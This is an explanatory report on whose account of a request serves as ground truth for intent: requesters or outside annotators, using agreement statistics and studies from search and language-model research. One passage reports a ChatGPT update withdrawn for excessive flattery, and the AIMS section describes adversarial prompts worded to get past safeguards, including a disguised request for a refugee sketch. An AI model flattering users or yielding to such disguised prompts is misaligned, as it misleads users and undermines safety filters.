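# Who decides what a user meant: original requesters and outside annotators as ground truth for intent

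## Whose account of a request counts as correct

In research on search engines and language models, intent means what a person wants a request to achieve, including what they leave unsaid. To test whether a model has recognised an intent, researchers compare its guess with a ground truth, an answer they treat as correct. That answer usually has to come from somebody's account of what was wanted, and accounts differ. The account can come from the requester, who wrote the request to meet a need of their own, or from an outside annotator, who labels the request without having had that need.

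Suppose a programmer pastes only this line into a chat assistant: "TypeError: 'NoneType' object is not subscriptable". Python gives this error when code tries to look up an item in an empty value. The programmer knows that and could patch the line in a minute, but she wants to find out why a function that returned data yesterday returns nothing today. One outside annotator writes "wants the code fixed". Another assumes she is a beginner and writes "wants the error explained". A language model labels the request "wants help finding the bug, has not supplied enough code". All three labels are plausible given only the pasted line.

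Such messages are common enough that *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 real coding sessions, has a category for them, "Log Paste". The label describes what the message contains but not its purpose, although the scheme groups it with messages reporting that an earlier fix failed. *WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of how models handle information-seeking, sorts prompts by purpose. The programmer's pasted error arguably fits both its "coding" category, which covers fixing code, and its "no request" category, which covers text with no clear instruction or question.

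### Three meanings of intent

A study may use "intent" to mean what the requester had in mind while writing, what the requester later says they had in mind, or what a reasonable reader would take the request to mean. This report calls these intent at writing, reported intent and apparent intent.

Intent at writing, reported intent and apparent intent can differ for a single error message. Suppose the programmer sends it to learn what had changed, and the assistant replies with a corrected line that makes her program run. A week later, a researcher shows her the log and asks what she had wanted, and she says "a fix." That is her reported intent, and it is also the apparent intent if most readers agree with the first annotator. A model that guessed "wants a fix" is then right by those two standards but wrong by her intent at writing, and the reverse is true of a model that guessed "wants to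 know what changed." Over a few hundred requests like this, the choice of ground truth could decide which model looks better.

Nobody can directly observe what a requester intended at the time of writing. Researchers can get closer by asking sooner, but the requester may not have had a settled intent to report. Someone who pastes in an error message, for example, may just want the problem to go away. Researchers can collect reported intent, but it depends on the requester's memory and on what they have seen since writing. Apparent intent is the easiest to collect, since any reader can supply it, and for some purposes it is the right thing to measure. A company choosing one default reply to a request that millions of people send has good reason to care what most of them would mean by it.

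Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, mention a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later objects that it should be vegan. The user may have been vegan all along and forgotten to say so, or may have thought of it only after seeing the recipe. The chat log could look the same either way, and few people reading only the first message would have guessed that the recipe should be vegan. The researchers were studying users' corrections as a signal for improving models, and they set this kind aside as personal. They had a model keep only the corrections that held something useful for every future user with the same question, and it kept 47.9% of them. A human reviewer marked 86.1% of a sample of 165 of the model's decisions as correct. This filter is sensible for a general-purpose model, but it favours apparent intent over what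 the individual wanted. The *WildSEEK* guidelines make a similar choice by letting annotators use the conversation before the prompt they are labelling but not the user's later turns, so the vegan correction would not count.

Research on emotion suggests when an outsider's reading is likely to differ from the writer's. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that people assigned to their own posts with labels from outsiders, both human and model. Outsiders matched the writers almost perfectly when the post named the feeling explicitly. When the cues were weaker, they added emotions the writer had not chosen or missed ones the writer had. Intent is different from emotion, but a bare error message certainly gives weak cues too. The study also classed some of the writers' own labels as spurious, mostly on posts where the writer and outsider disagreed, so a mismatch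 doesn't necessarily mean the outsider was wrong.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent labels of the same request agree. Validity is how closely labels match what they are supposed to measure, here the requester's intent. A kitchen scale that reads 40 grams heavy every time is reliable but not valid.

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of requests on which two annotators agree, but that share flatters them when one label is very common. Two people who wrote "wants a fix" on nearly everything would agree nearly always, even with their eyes shut. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

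κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator assigned labels at random but kept their own label frequencies. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

In an invented case, two annotators label the same 100 requests. Each writes "wants a fix" on 80 of them, and their labels match on 84.

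| | B: wants a fix | B: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wants a fix | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| A: something else | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

By chance, both would write "wants a fix" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the requests and "something else" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so p_e = 0.68. Then κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.50. The 84% agreement was high mostly because both used "wants a fix" so often, which hid their disagreement on the rarer label. Of the 20 requests that A marked as "something else", B agreed on only 12.

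In *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of the prompts people address to the chatbot Grok on social media, two research assistants labeled the intent of a sample of prompts. Their agreement was κ = 0.673, which the study calls substantial. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), which tests whether models ask for missing details, two people extracted the intent and the details from each query and reached κ = 0.87. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the second was probably easier because it concerned what was present in the text. Agreement on what is in the text doesn't show what the requester left out.

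Disagreement between annotators limits how accurate their labels can be. When two annotators choose different labels, at least one is wrong, so the 16 disagreements in the invented case mean that at least 16 of the 200 labels are wrong, and the pair's average accuracy cannot exceed 92%. Agreement, however, does not guarantee any minimum accuracy. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, treat reliability as a prerequisite for demonstrating validity, but warn that it does not guarantee validity, since two observers may share a prejudice.

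Two annotators can agree perfectly and still misjudge what many requesters wanted. Suppose both label the same 80 of 100 requests "wants a fix" and the other 20 "something else", so κ = 1. If the requesters wanted an explanation in 30 of those 80 cases, and the annotators were right about the rest, each annotator has an accuracy of 70%. Between either annotator and the requesters, p_e is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50, which makes κ only 0.40. Adding more annotators who read the requests in the same way would not help.

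Annotators can also be right fairly often and still agree very little. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) reports a study of language models in virtual worlds with several users, in which four annotators had to work out whom a message was addressed to. From the text alone they were right 54.5% of the time, no better than chance. On 25 other items, which included a line of spatial information, they were right 71.6% of the time, but their agreement was still very low, at 0.101 on Fleiss' κ, a relative of Cohen's κ for more than two annotators. Even at that accuracy, two people whose mistakes are unrelated would agree on only about 59% of items, which gives a κ of about 0.19 if the two possible answers are equally common. A majority vote can correct unrelated mistakes, but not the 30 shared mistakes in the invented case. The researchers could tell that accuracy had risen only because they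 had an answer key.

### Training on a reader's guess

The same problem arises in training whenever outsiders decide which reply a user would have wanted. The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors, called labelers, wrote example replies to prompts and ranked sets of four to nine model replies to the same prompt. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and OpenAI then trained the language model to produce replies that the reward model scored highly. Many of the prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models. The labelers had to infer what the customer intended and skip prompts whose task was very unclear.

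The researchers wanted a model that acts in accordance with users' intentions. They acknowledged that "our labelers are not the users who generated the prompts", so what a user intended could differ from what a labeler inferred from reading the prompt. Andrei Broder had warned about guessing intent from web queries twenty years earlier. The researchers wrote that they aligned the model to the inferred intention "for simplicity". If a programmer pastes an error to find out what had changed, but a labeler reads it as a request for corrected code and ranks the replies accordingly, the reward model learns to favour corrected code without the programmer having any say.

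The paper's agreement figures compare labelers with one another. Those who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time, and a separately hired group who produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. If each comparison is a choice between two replies that are equally likely to win, 72.6% corresponds to a κ of about 0.45. The new group also preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3, which is decent evidence that the model had not merely picked up its trainers' tastes. But the new group were also outsiders, so this test would not catch a misreading that comes naturally to any outsider. Most comparisons had only one labeler, to save money, so disagreement on those items could not be measured.

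How much it mattered in 2022 that labelers, rather than customers, judged the replies is debatable. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and customers seem very unlikely to have reversed so large a margin. The choice of judge should matter more when both replies are competent but are based on different readings of the request.

Outsiders' labels can also lose their attribution when they are used to train a model. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) trains models to classify prompts as harmful or safe. In one set-up, it gives a teacher model expert annotators' intent labels as "ground truth" and instructs it to argue for those labels in its final reasoning without mentioning that it was given them. The resulting argument about what the requester wanted doesn't show that it began as an outsider's reading.

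Developers have since brought users' own reactions into training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's models towards replies that users mark with a heart, because expert annotators may not share everyday users' priorities. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of its rewards and that the company withdrew within days for excessive flattery. These reactions come from the requester, but they record only whether the requester liked the reply, so what the requester wanted still has to be inferred.

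Follow-up messages carry more information, but the evidence on training with them is mixed. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that using the content of users' feedback helped on short, human-designed questions but not on longer, more complex ones. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) nevertheless trains on the feedback implicit in real conversations instead of curated rankings. Don-Yehiya and colleagues are more optimistic. They asked models to revise flawed replies with and without the user's complaint. On real conversations, the larger model resolved the issue in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without, and the smaller model in 53% and 26%. But a third model scored the revisions, and its agreement with the researchers' own check of 63 real cases was low (κ = 0.24). Agreement was higher (κ = 0.81) on replies where the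 researchers had planted the errors, and the complaint still helped there, so it seems more certain that complaints help than how much they help.

AI companies still use outside raters. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the replies; Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026), reviewers can get additional context from summaries produced by ChatGPT's memory feature. That context should help somewhat, but reviewers still have to guess what the user meant.

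Researchers have looked for a ground truth for intent in several ways. Some use only outside annotators, so they can measure reliability but can't check the labels against the requester's own account. Others have the requester and an outsider label the same request, then count how often the labels match. Search researchers have also had requesters and outsiders judge the same results, which tests whether the results were useful rather than what the request meant. To find out how stable requesters' own accounts are, a study can measure self-agreement, which is how often a person gives the same label when asked about the same item again. An experimenter can also set the goal in advance. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* does this by starting with complete queries and making them vague, so the correct answer is already known. Some studies use a language model for the labelling or scoring, but it may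 misread a request in the same way as the model under test.

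## Studies that rely on outside annotators alone

Studies of what people ask chatbots usually start from logs, and the researchers can no longer reach most of the people who wrote the requests. So the researchers label the requests themselves or have someone else do it. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions between programmers and AI coding agents, describes the procedure step by step.

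Two annotators, both authors of the paper, revised a codebook (a written list of categories and rules for applying them) until they agreed on ten examples. Each then labelled another 90 prompts alone, choosing among seven intents such as creating, understanding or testing code. They picked the same intent for 68 of the 90, or 75.6% (κ = 0.709), and settled the other 22 by discussion. The 90 prompts and the first ten gave them 100 "gold labels", which they used to choose a language model to label the rest of the data. The best model matched 76% of the gold labels for intent, about as often as the annotators had matched each other before discussion.

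Annotators can correct slips and misread rules by discussing their disagreements, but they can't learn anything new about the programmer this way. If one annotator read a pasted error as a request for a fix and the other read it as a request for an explanation, the gold label may depend on who argued better. That label then carries the same weight as one they agreed on from the start.

Other teams vary the early steps. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's workplace assistant, combined a list of categories from product managers with categories that a model had drawn from public chatbot conversations. The researchers labelled one prompt per conversation but supplied three others as context, since a prompt like "give me 10 more" means little alone. Anthropic, in the appendix to a study of about 4.5 million Claude conversations from April 2025, describes revising its definitions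 on public data until people and Claude agreed more than 80% of the time. Such revision is a good way to find unclear wording, but it can also raise agreement by shifting a definition from what the requester wanted towards what any reader can see.

### How well annotators agree

In *Intent-Driven Semantic ID Generation for Grounded Conversational News Recommendation* (2026), seven experts sorted 500 dialogues with a news recommender into six intents and reached a κ of 0.81. Their guidelines tied intents to visible signs such as the length of the user's history or keywords of negative feedback, and the researchers credit the agreement to "observable signals rather than subjective interpretation". Annotators can apply such rules consistently without knowing whether a reader who complains about "another election story" wants better election coverage or none at all.

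Agreement is harder to reach when the categories describe a state of mind. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2026), a study of educational dialogues, two research assistants labelled students' intent in 80 sessions and reached κ = 0.78. They first needed long discussions, particularly about how to tell a genuinely confused student from a frustrated one who just wanted the answer. Those discussions taught the assistants to make the distinction in the same way, but only the students could have said whether it was correct.

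*Asking Grok* used two assistants to check the intent labels that Google's Gemma 3 model had given to 169,137 prompts. The assistants reviewed 500 prompt–reply pairs spread across nine intents, along with the surrounding conversation and any images, and agreed on intent at κ = 0.67. For posts not in English, they read translations made by the same Gemma model. Most prompts in the full data were not in English, so a phrase that Gemma misunderstood could have led the model and both assistants to the same error, which their agreement would not have revealed.

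The lowest figure comes from Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), who studied how people's use of chatbots changes over time. They wanted to know whether a chatbot had completed the user's main task. To test a model's answers, the two of them labelled 300 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access. Neither saw the other's labels or the model's. They agreed on 62%, which gives κ = 0.25. Leaving out conversations marked as non-English, their labels fell like this:

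| | B: not completed | B: partly completed | B: completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: not completed | 15 | 7 | 51 |
| A: partly completed | 1 | 12 | 30 |
| A: completed | 1 | 7 | 130 |

Annotator B chose "completed" for 211 of these 254 conversations, and annotator A chose it for 138. The 51 conversations in the top right corner were mostly chats with no concrete task, such as when someone types "Hi" and the chatbot asks what it can do. Both annotators presumably understood the greeting, but they differed on whether it contains a task that a chatbot can complete. The person who typed it may only have wanted to see whether the chatbot worked.

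The researchers also sampled equal numbers of conversations that the model had marked completed, partly completed and not completed. Conversations marked not completed are rare in the full data, so raw agreement on ordinary conversations would probably be higher. The researchers treat the labels cautiously, as a sign of how concrete a task was.

### The AIMS dataset

Six university students annotated AIMS, the dataset in *Paved with True Intents*. They read prompts that a group of classifiers could not confidently call safe or harmful. About 70% of these were adversarial, meaning they were worded to get past a model's safeguards. The students saw only the prompt. For each one, they wrote a sentence in their own words describing what the user was after, then rated its harm on a four-point scale from "Completely Safe" to "Completely Harmful". The researchers told them to infer the goal but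 to assume nothing about the user's true motivation beyond what the text supported.

After the researchers collapsed the scale to safe or harmful, agreement was κ = 0.55, but two people can agree that a prompt is harmful and still disagree about what its author wanted. To compare the intent sentences, the researchers used software to turn each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close the lists were. The average similarity was 0.62, where 1 means identical. This is hard to interpret because two sentences about the same prompt will share a topic even if they describe different goals. People also find it hard to decide when two descriptions match. When two people checked 100 model-written intents against the students' versions, they agreed on whether to reject them in 80% of cases (κ = 0.597).

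Only 225 of the 1,275 prompts had more than one annotator. The researchers put all 225 in the training set so that no prompt could appear in both the training and test sets. As a result, every "correct" intent in the AIMS test set is one student's reading of the prompt. Annotators spent a median of 57 seconds on each label.

The students' harm labels differed from those in the source dataset on 27.5% of prompts. To find out which set was more useful, the researchers trained the same classifier on each. The students' labels raised its average F1 score, which balances missed harmful prompts against false alarms, from 0.800 to 0.811 on held-out data. Adding their intent sentences raised it to 0.822. These modest gains suggest that the sentences carry useful information, but don't show that they correctly describe why people wrote the prompts.

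### A study that only looks like this design

Bodonhelyi, Yang and colleagues (2024) reported in *User Intent Recognition and Satisfaction with Large Language Models* that GPT-3.5 recognised intent correctly 75.28% of the time and GPT-4 89.64%. The participants labelled prompts they had written themselves, so these scores do not measure agreement with outside annotators.

The participants did not write these prompts out of any need of their own, though. Each was given ten conversations from an existing dataset to continue. The model then classified each new prompt into one of 24 intents, and the participant accepted that label or picked another. People who saw "Factual Queries" already filled in may have kept it when "Explanatory Inquiries" would have been slightly better, so the scores could be too high. The participants knew what they meant better than an outsider would, but they had less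 at stake than someone with a real problem.

### Why annotators disagree

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model of error from survey research and psychological testing. They write a label as a true value plus three kinds of error:

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Y_ijt is the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t, and μ_j is the item's true value. β_j is error from the item, which may be ambiguous or difficult. ρ_i is the annotator's lasting tendency, such as one due to expertise or bias, and σ_ijt is a momentary lapse.

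Requests are often difficult to judge because they leave something out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several annotators compared the same pairs of chatbot replies. One prompt, "Pretend you are a postgresql server", referred to a common database program. In one reply, the chatbot introduced itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it displayed the line where a user would type a database command, and waited. The person could have wanted either. Missing detail played a part in 20% of the disagreements examined in one dataset and 22% in the other. Differences over length were about twice as common, at 38% and 44%. The annotators were choosing between replies, so some may have agreed on what the user meant and just preferred shorter answers.

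Annotators also bring different knowledge. Chew and colleagues give the example of a claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. An annotator with medical expertise marks it true every time and one without marks it false every time, so repeating the question doesn't help. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites work in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academics. A similar split is likely over the pasted Python error, since someone who has never programmed may take any error message for a beginner's request for help.

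Sometimes annotators understand a request equally well but disagree on its label because it fits more than one category. A bank customer who asks to close a savings account and move the balance to a checking account has made two requests. In the data used for *Multi-View Zero-Shot Open Intent Induction from Dialogues* (2023), that message fits both the label for closing accounts and the label for transfers. *Asking Grok* gives "Who is right?" as an example of its "Debate" category, but someone who asks it under a disputed post may well want the facts checked, which belongs under "Verification". *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) reports the same problem with whole datasets. Its two researchers classified 129 datasets on six characteristics and agreed almost perfectly on five, but agreement on intent was 0.606, mainly because broad collections held prompts with overlapping purposes.

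Some labels are also wrong. BANKING77, which *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020) introduced, sorts 13,083 customer-service queries into 77 intents, some of which partly overlap. In *Label Errors in BANKING77*, Ying and Thomas (2022) used two automated methods to look for mistakes and flagged more than 1,400 of the 10,003 training queries, about 14%. When they removed the suspect queries, their classifier's F1 score rose by 4.5%. Removing hard but correctly labelled queries could also raise the score, so 14% is better read as the share worth checking. Xu and Jurgens cite Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), who found that individual annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

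It can be hard to tell a mistake from an unusual but defensible reading. *VariErr NLI* (2024) tried to separate them by asking annotators for reasons. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, and explained every label. All four then judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label, without knowing who had written it. A label that its own annotator later rejects is probably an error, while one that the others accept, though they chose differently, is more likely a plausible alternative. The same method would work for intent, separating careless readings of a request from reasonable ones, and would often leave several reasonable readings.

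### Majority labels and full distributions

Researchers call such differences human label variation, which *EVADE* (2025), a study of error detection, defines as different but plausible labels for the same item. Many who study it would rather keep the spread of labels than reduce it to one label. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that researchers should fix disagreement caused by lapses of attention or unclear guidelines, which is noise, but record disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences, because it is information.

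Suppose ten outsiders label the programmer's pasted error. Six write "wants a fix", three "wants an explanation" and one "wants help finding the bug". By majority the answer is "wants a fix", exactly as it would be if all ten had agreed. Now let two models guess. The first gives the three readings probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1%, and the second gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. Both favour the majority label, so both get full marks for accuracy. A researcher who has kept the distribution can compare the models by cross-entropy instead:

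H(p, q) = −Σ p_k ln q_k

Here p_k is the share of annotators who chose label k, and q_k is the probability the model gave it. A lower score is better. The first model scores 1.46 and the second 0.90, because the first gave nearly all the probability to one label when the annotators disagreed about the request. The second model's predictions provide a much better reason to ask the programmer a question before answering.

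Zhang and colleagues found a similar loss in training. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, even after the researchers excluded cases where everyone was nearly indifferent. Reward models scored one reply above the other by about as much when the annotators had split as when they had agreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority did not fix this. Having the model predict a range of scores for each reply worked better, improving its ability to separate contested pairs from agreed ones by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

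A majority can also outvote the one annotator who knows what the user meant. Xu and Jurgens point out that true experts may be in the minority on complex tasks. Weighting annotators by reliability won't necessarily correct this. The classic method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rate together, using only the annotators' labels. If four annotators misread a piece of slang that the fifth grew up with, the method will tend to rate the fifth as the unreliable one.

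The distribution would keep that fifth reading on record, but it still only describes how annotators read the request. If three annotators in ten write "wants an explanation" and six write that the programmer wants a fix, that does not show that 30% of the people who paste this error want an explanation, or that this programmer's own purpose was 60% a fix. The spread of readings is arguably the best ground truth available for apparent intent, but for intent at writing it is mostly useful for identifying which requests to be careful with.

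### The case for outsiders

Outside annotators are cheap and available. At the median pace, all 1,724 labels in AIMS would take about 27 hours of work. *Asking Grok* covers 169,137 posts, and its researchers could not plausibly have interviewed the people who wrote them, 76.8% of whom had called on Grok only once. Answers given months later would also have depended as much on what people remembered as on what they had meant.

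Privacy can prevent researchers from contacting users. Besides WildChat, Hicke and Tomlinson analysed 812,650 conversations that 11,905 people had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They had only anonymous identifiers and did not try to identify anyone. Privacy is also a reason to keep outsiders from reading the conversations. Language models labelled the Copilot chats, and the two researchers checked the completion labels on WildChat, where people had agreed to share their conversations. The check may not apply well to Copilot, because they found that WildChat has far more highly practised users.

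The best argument for outside annotators is that some requesters have a reason to lie. One AIMS prompt, presented as research into how people perceive humour, asks for a sketch that uses misdirection and only seems to be about refugees. A student summed up the goal as "Get a script for a comedy sketch about refugees" and rated it "Uncertain Harmful". If the requester wanted hateful material, they would probably have answered a follow-up question with more talk of research. Such disguises seem to work on labellers, since the students changed the label from safe to harmful on 18.7% of adversarial prompts, compared with 7.0% of the others.

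Outside annotators can also be too suspicious. Another AIMS prompt is a request for an insult for someone with a hairy back, and it is labeled "Completely Harmful". The requester might have been a bully, a novelist, or a man joking with his brothers about his own hairy back. A safety filter has to treat them all alike because they all send the same words, so it makes sense to judge the prompt by the purpose a reasonable reader would infer, and the requester's private reason matters less.

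### Where outsider labels run out

Without labels from requesters, researchers can find disagreement but can't say who is right. The equation from Chew and colleagues helps explain why. If many annotators label a prompt on many occasions, the momentary lapses σ average out, and so do the personal tendencies ρ, provided they don't all lean the same way. This leaves μ_j + β_j, the true value plus the error the prompt causes in everyone. Suppose a prompt deserves a 4 on the AIMS harm scale, but its cover story makes every reader rate it two points too low. Its labels would look the same as those for a prompt that deserves a 2.

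Separating the two terms requires knowing μ_j from another source. An experimenter who deliberately removes details from a request knows it, as in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*. An honest requester can also supply it, and search researchers have asked people about their own queries and measured how far outsiders' labels differ from theirs. A model that stands in for an annotator only adds another Y, possibly with the same β. The programmers in *SWE-chat* had pushed their sessions to public GitHub repositories, so someone could still ask them about the 22 disputed prompts, though they may not remember what they meant.

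## Studies that compare people's own labels with outsiders' labels

Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability and validity of query intent assessments*, had searchers and outsiders label the same 605 web queries. Eleven of their colleagues, all academic scientists or PhD students, installed a browser plugin that logged their Google queries. Every so often they labelled those from the previous 48 hours on seven dimensions, leaving out any they wanted to keep private. Four of the paper's authors then labelled the queries as outsiders, using the same form, with at least two of them labelling each query.

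One of the dimensions, action type, comes from *A taxonomy of web search* (Broder, 2002), which divides queries into informational, navigational and transactional. Someone who types "compaq" to reach that company's website is making a navigational query, and someone who wants to do something online, such as shop or download a file, is making a transactional one. Broder also warned that inferring what someone wanted from the query alone was "usually a wild guess".

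*Collection and Analysis of Ground Truth Data for Query Intent* (Sappelli, Verberne and colleagues, 2012) describes how the team gathered the searchers' labels. The table lists shortened versions of the questions and the average κ for each dimension, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Dimension | Question | Between outsiders | Outsider and searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | What is the query about? | 0.56 (0.19) | 0.42 (0.16) |
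| Action type | Find information, do something online, or reach a known site? | 0.29 (0.20) | 0.09 (0.08) |
| Modus | Text, image, video, map or other? | 0.41 (0.14) | 0.22 (0.10) |
| Source authority | How much does a trustworthy source matter? | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.10 (0.03) |
| Time sensitivity | Is it tied to a moment in time? | 0.48 (0.08) | 0.14 (0.04) |
| Spatial sensitivity | Is it tied to a place? | 0.69 (0.07) | 0.41 (0.04) |
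| Specificity | One specific fact or general information? | 0.26 (0.10) | 0.05 (0.09) |

The researchers count a κ of 0.4 or more as moderate agreement. The outsiders reached that level with one another on four dimensions, but with the searchers on only two, topic and spatial sensitivity. The two levels of agreement differ significantly on every dimension. On source authority, the outsiders agreed slightly more with the searchers than with one another, but agreement was very low in both cases.

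The shortfall is worse than it looks. If the searchers' labels were all correct and the outsiders' mistakes were unrelated, an outsider would agree with the searcher more than with a second outsider, because only one of the two would be making mistakes. Treating κ as roughly a correlation, the expected figure is a square root:

κ(outsider, searcher) ≈ √κ(outsider, outsider)

For time sensitivity, this gives √0.48, or about 0.69, but the study found 0.14. For topic, it gives 0.75, but the study found 0.42. So the outsiders must have made some of the same mistakes, or the searchers' labels were unreliable, or both.

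Outsiders could make the same mistakes as each other when a query leaves out what the searcher wants. Sappelli and colleagues found that only 2 of the 90 queries that searchers marked as highly time-sensitive contained a word to do with time. Searchers wanted an image for 33 queries, none of which contained a word like "image" or "picture". One of these was just "photosynthesis". Two outsiders would probably both assume that this searcher wanted to read about it, so they would agree and both be wrong. Searchers also marked 331 queries as highly specific, and 187 of these were only one or two words long, so short queries weren't necessarily vague.

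The dimensions on which outsiders agreed more with each other were still generally those on which they agreed more with the searchers (the correlation across the seven dimensions is about 0.82). But agreement between outsiders was a poor guide to how well they judged any one dimension. They agreed with each other about as much on time sensitivity (0.48) as on topic (0.56), but they agreed with the searchers three times as much on topic.

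The result for action type needs careful interpretation because the searchers called 546 of the 605 queries informational, and when one label is that common, κ can be low even if most labels match. Suppose there were only two labels, and searchers chose "informational" for 90% of queries and outsiders for 80%. Chance agreement would be 74%, so a κ of 0.09 would mean their labels matched on about 76% of queries. That is still less than the 90% match with searchers that would come from calling every query informational.

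Eleven academics are also a narrow sample. They labelled 55 queries each on average, but with a standard deviation of 73, so a few people must have supplied a large share. Computers were a topic in 250 queries, and science was a topic in 193. The outsiders had designed the labelling scheme and could easily have shared an understanding of "high" time sensitivity that their colleagues lacked. This would lower their agreement with the searchers even on queries they understood. However, the outsiders were labelling queries from people in their own line of work, which should be easier than labelling strangers' queries.

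Seeing more of a person's activity may help outside annotators less than expected. Russell, Tang and colleagues (2009), in *Task Behaviors During Web Search*, labelled 700 complete search sessions by hand, then had 23 searchers label 252 days of their own sessions. The researchers concluded that outsiders have great difficulty telling where one task ends and another begins, or what the searcher's goal is, and that searchers label their own sessions most accurately.

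### When searchers mislabel their own queries

Verberne and colleagues encourage researchers to use searchers' own labels as test data where possible. Lewandowski, Drechsler and von Mach (2012) had already collected such labels from members of the public for *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries*, and they came to doubt the searchers' labels as well as the outsiders'.

The study began with 49,919 queries from T-Online, a large German search portal. Two paid crowdworkers judged whether each query was navigational, transactional, commercial (the person might want to buy something) or local. A query could have several labels, and a query with none counted as informational. Then, for just over a week, the portal showed a survey link to people who entered one of these queries, and 549 of them took part. They answered multiple-choice questions based on Broder's and described their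 perfect search result in their own words. The survey appeared alongside the search results, so few of them would have forgotten what they wanted.

The searcher and the crowd gave exactly the same labels for only 11% of queries, with a mismatch on any one label counting as disagreement. On individual labels, they agreed for 85% of queries on local, 62% on transactional, 60% on commercial and 45% on navigational. If agreement on each label were independent, all four would match for about 14% of queries, which is close to the observed 11%.

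The 85% agreement on local queries is no better than chance. Both sides thought local queries were rare, and the figure includes every query that both agreed was not local. Chance alone would produce 85% to 90% agreement, depending on how one counts queries that split the crowdworkers. For navigational queries, the observed 45% is barely better than the 37% to 44% that chance would produce.

Many of the searchers' answers were also hard to believe, so the researchers checked them for plausibility. An answer failed if the query contained a web address or a well-known site's name, such as "Facebook.com" or Yahoo, but the searcher had not marked it as navigational, meaning a search for a site they already knew. It also failed if the commercial label did not suit the query, as when someone looking for eBay reported no commercial interest. The researchers also looked for people who had described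 their searching in general instead of the query they had just entered, such as one who wrote that the perfect result would be "To select intelligently".

About 76% of the answers failed at least one check. When the researchers dropped the check on free-text answers, 260 of the 549 passed, and they compared these with the crowd's labels again. The crowd ranges in the table run from the share where both workers chose the label to the share where at least one did.

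| Label | Searchers, all 549 | Crowd, same queries | Searchers, 260 plausible | Crowd, same queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigational | 34.6% | 68.3–79.6% | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Transactional | 78.1% | 31.3–64.9% | 73.5% | 57.3% |
| Commercial | 30.8% | 24.8–44.6% | 27.3% | 41.2% |
| Local | 6.7% | 4.0–9.3% | 4.6% | 11.5% |
| Informational | 38.6% | 8.0% | 38.9% | 16.5% |

After the filter, the searchers' labels were much closer to the crowd's on navigational queries, but largely because the filter removed searchers who disagreed with an outsider's reading. Of the 289 answers removed, 245 had not been marked navigational. It's hard to think of a reason for typing "Facebook.com" other than to reach the site, but someone who types "Google" might want news about the company. On transactional and informational queries, where the filter had no direct effect of this kind, large differences remained.

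The researchers also had reasons to distrust the crowd workers. Across the full set of queries, 11% were labelled transactional if both workers had to agree, and 39% if one was enough. Searchers who had typed the same query seldom agreed with each other either, although people can type the same words and want different things. The researchers suspected that searchers had misread the questionnaire, or that Broder's categories are less obvious to the public than to specialists. They also considered that some people might not have known what they were looking for. They advised using several expert annotators with clear instructions, nearly the opposite of what Verberne and colleagues recommend.

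Click data partly support the crowdworkers' labels for navigational queries. Among queries where at least 90% of clicks went to the first result, both crowdworkers chose the navigational label for 81%, and neither did for 5%. The clicks came from everyone who entered the query over 19 months, so they suggest that the crowdworkers had a fair idea of what people usually wanted (apparent intent), but they don't show what any one survey participant wanted.

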